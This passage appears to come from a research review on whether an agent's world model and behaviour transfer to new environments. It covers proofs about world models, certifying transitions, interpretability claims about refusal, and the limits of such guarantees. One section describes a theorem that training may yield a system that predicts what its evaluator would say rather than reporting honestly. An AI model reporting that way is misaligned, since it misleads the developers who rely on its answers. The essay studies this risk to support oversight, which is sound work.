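Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, and a goal can require up to n steps in a given order. The agent's success rate on every such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of moving from one state to another after any action, with an error of at most

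√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 50% and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 7 percentage points if δ is 0.1, and 22 points if δ is 0.9. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. If pressing a button sometimes opens a door, the observer could ask for either at most 30 openings in 100 presses or more than 30, then vary the number until the agent's choice switches. The number at which it switches shows roughly how often the button works. This method doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the next step, because the same policy can be optimal for it whatever the probabilities are.

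Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

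A model that is good enough for every goal in one environment may not be good enough for another. Suppose two lamps always switch on and off together, and no action available to the agent affects only one of them. The agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether the first lamp controls the second. That knowledge matters only if the wiring changes. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent's skill at many tasks is therefore limited evidence about how it will behave after a causal mechanism in its environment changes.

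### What a policy doesn't reveal

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents can be competent at everything. They prove that if an agent's policy is less than optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, any guarantee of its success fails for some sufficiently long goal. They expect real agents to know some parts of their environment well and others badly.

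They also prove that a policy can't show where an agent's knowledge is wrong. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. Suppose the agent achieves less than half of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 10 steps, and the best possible rate on one of them is 80%. Then there is a false model in which the agent is at least 90% as good as the best policy, but which gets at least one transition probability wrong by more than 1.7 percentage points, and possibly by much more. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent and works backwards from its choices could arrive at this false model without noticing the error.

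Lu and colleagues solve this by certifying one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals that depend only on that transition and compare the result with the transition's true probability. In their test environment, for goals of up to 100 steps, the error for a certified transition was guaranteed to be at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. In a 625-cell maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper on uncertified ones.

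Certification needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or records, much as checking a risk score needs outcomes from the target population. It can show whether the agent knows how the new environment works, but only after someone has measured how it works.

### Asking the agent

A language model can answer questions about what it would do, but none of the bounds use such answers. Bellot and colleagues doubt whether an observer can trust them. Friedl and colleagues prove that it is hard to guarantee honest answers by training, where an honest answer reports whatever the agent considers most likely. In one of their examples, developers train a system to say whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels, which are all accurate. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both goals lead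 to the same reward until the system is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

According to the theorem, if training could produce any agent that performs optimally on the training cases, it might produce the one that predicts the evaluator, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The theorem requires only one kind of case outside training where the evaluator would be wrong. In practice, training methods favor some solutions over others, as the experiments with game-playing agents showed, so the theorem doesn't imply that honesty is impossible or even unlikely. Developers who rely on the system's answers in new situations need evidence that training favors the honest solution.

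### Transport and claims about a model's internals

Interpretability researchers look inside a system instead of relying on its behavior. They try to find out what a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) represent. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work needs the same care about transport, because findings about a model's internals often fail on new inputs. For example, the effect of editing a fact stored in a model can disappear when a user rephrases the question.

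Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Researchers may claim that certain activations predict refusal, that changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, or that it would have refused a particular harmful request, rather than answered it, if the activations had been different. Each claim requires stronger evidence than the one before. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They based this on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures how papers are worded more than how often they are wrong.

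A transport formula could estimate how much of an effect on refusals will carry over from test prompts to users' prompts. Suppose a change to a model's activations raises refusals of harmful requests by 60 percentage points in English and by 10 points in other languages. If 90% of the test prompts are in English, the average effect in testing is 55 points. If only 40% of users' prompts are in English, the average effect for users is 30 points. This calculation is correct if the effect within each language is the same for test prompts and users' prompts. Joshi and colleagues propose, as a research question, using transport criteria to predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone edits the model. They haven't yet shown that this works.

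Some interpretability researchers prefer to judge a method by how well it does on practical tasks that stand in for the final goal, a more pragmatic approach that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail in use. This is right in principle, but Nastl and Hardt's results give the pragmatic approach some support. Ordinary models trained on all the features beat causal ones on every shift they tested, though those shifts may have been mild.

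### How well the theory fits real systems

The main argument for using transport theory in AI safety is that some environments are too dangerous or too numerous to test. If an agent would not choose a harmful action under any internal model that fits its past behavior, developers have a guarantee that no finite set of trials could provide. Wide bounds show that watching the agent for longer in the same environment won't help. Bellot and colleagues see this as a reason to design systems with explicit world models, or to find ways to infer the models that existing systems have learned.

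However, the guarantee depends on strong assumptions about rationality. Richens and colleagues note that most current systems don't satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Levine adds that maximizing expected utility exactly can require an unrealistic amount of computation. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also train a system never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. If a system's choices don't follow from one consistent model, it might take an action that the bounds rule out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a way to test for this consistency in a simple grid world. The method estimates an agent's beliefs from its activations and reports, infers its preferences from its behavior, and checks whether its actions are consistent with both.

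The examples are also very small. Bellot and colleagues' imaginary medical agent has two treatments and five types of patient, and they didn't test their bounds on a trained system. Their theorems assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops, whereas real patients' responses affect later treatment. In the experiments on world models, the researchers knew the environments' true probabilities.

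Researchers have no agreed causal diagram for a language model. The medical example has only a few variables, and everyone knows which one the second drug changes. A chatbot's input is a long text that researchers could describe by topic, language, the user's apparent expertise or many other features. If they treat every exact text as a separate value of Z, almost every new prompt has a P(z) of zero in training and the bounds are useless. Grouping prompts by a few features makes P(z) larger but assumes that the remaining details don't matter. Two teams that group the same prompts differently could calculate different bounds for the same chatbot, and its past behavior might not show which team was right.
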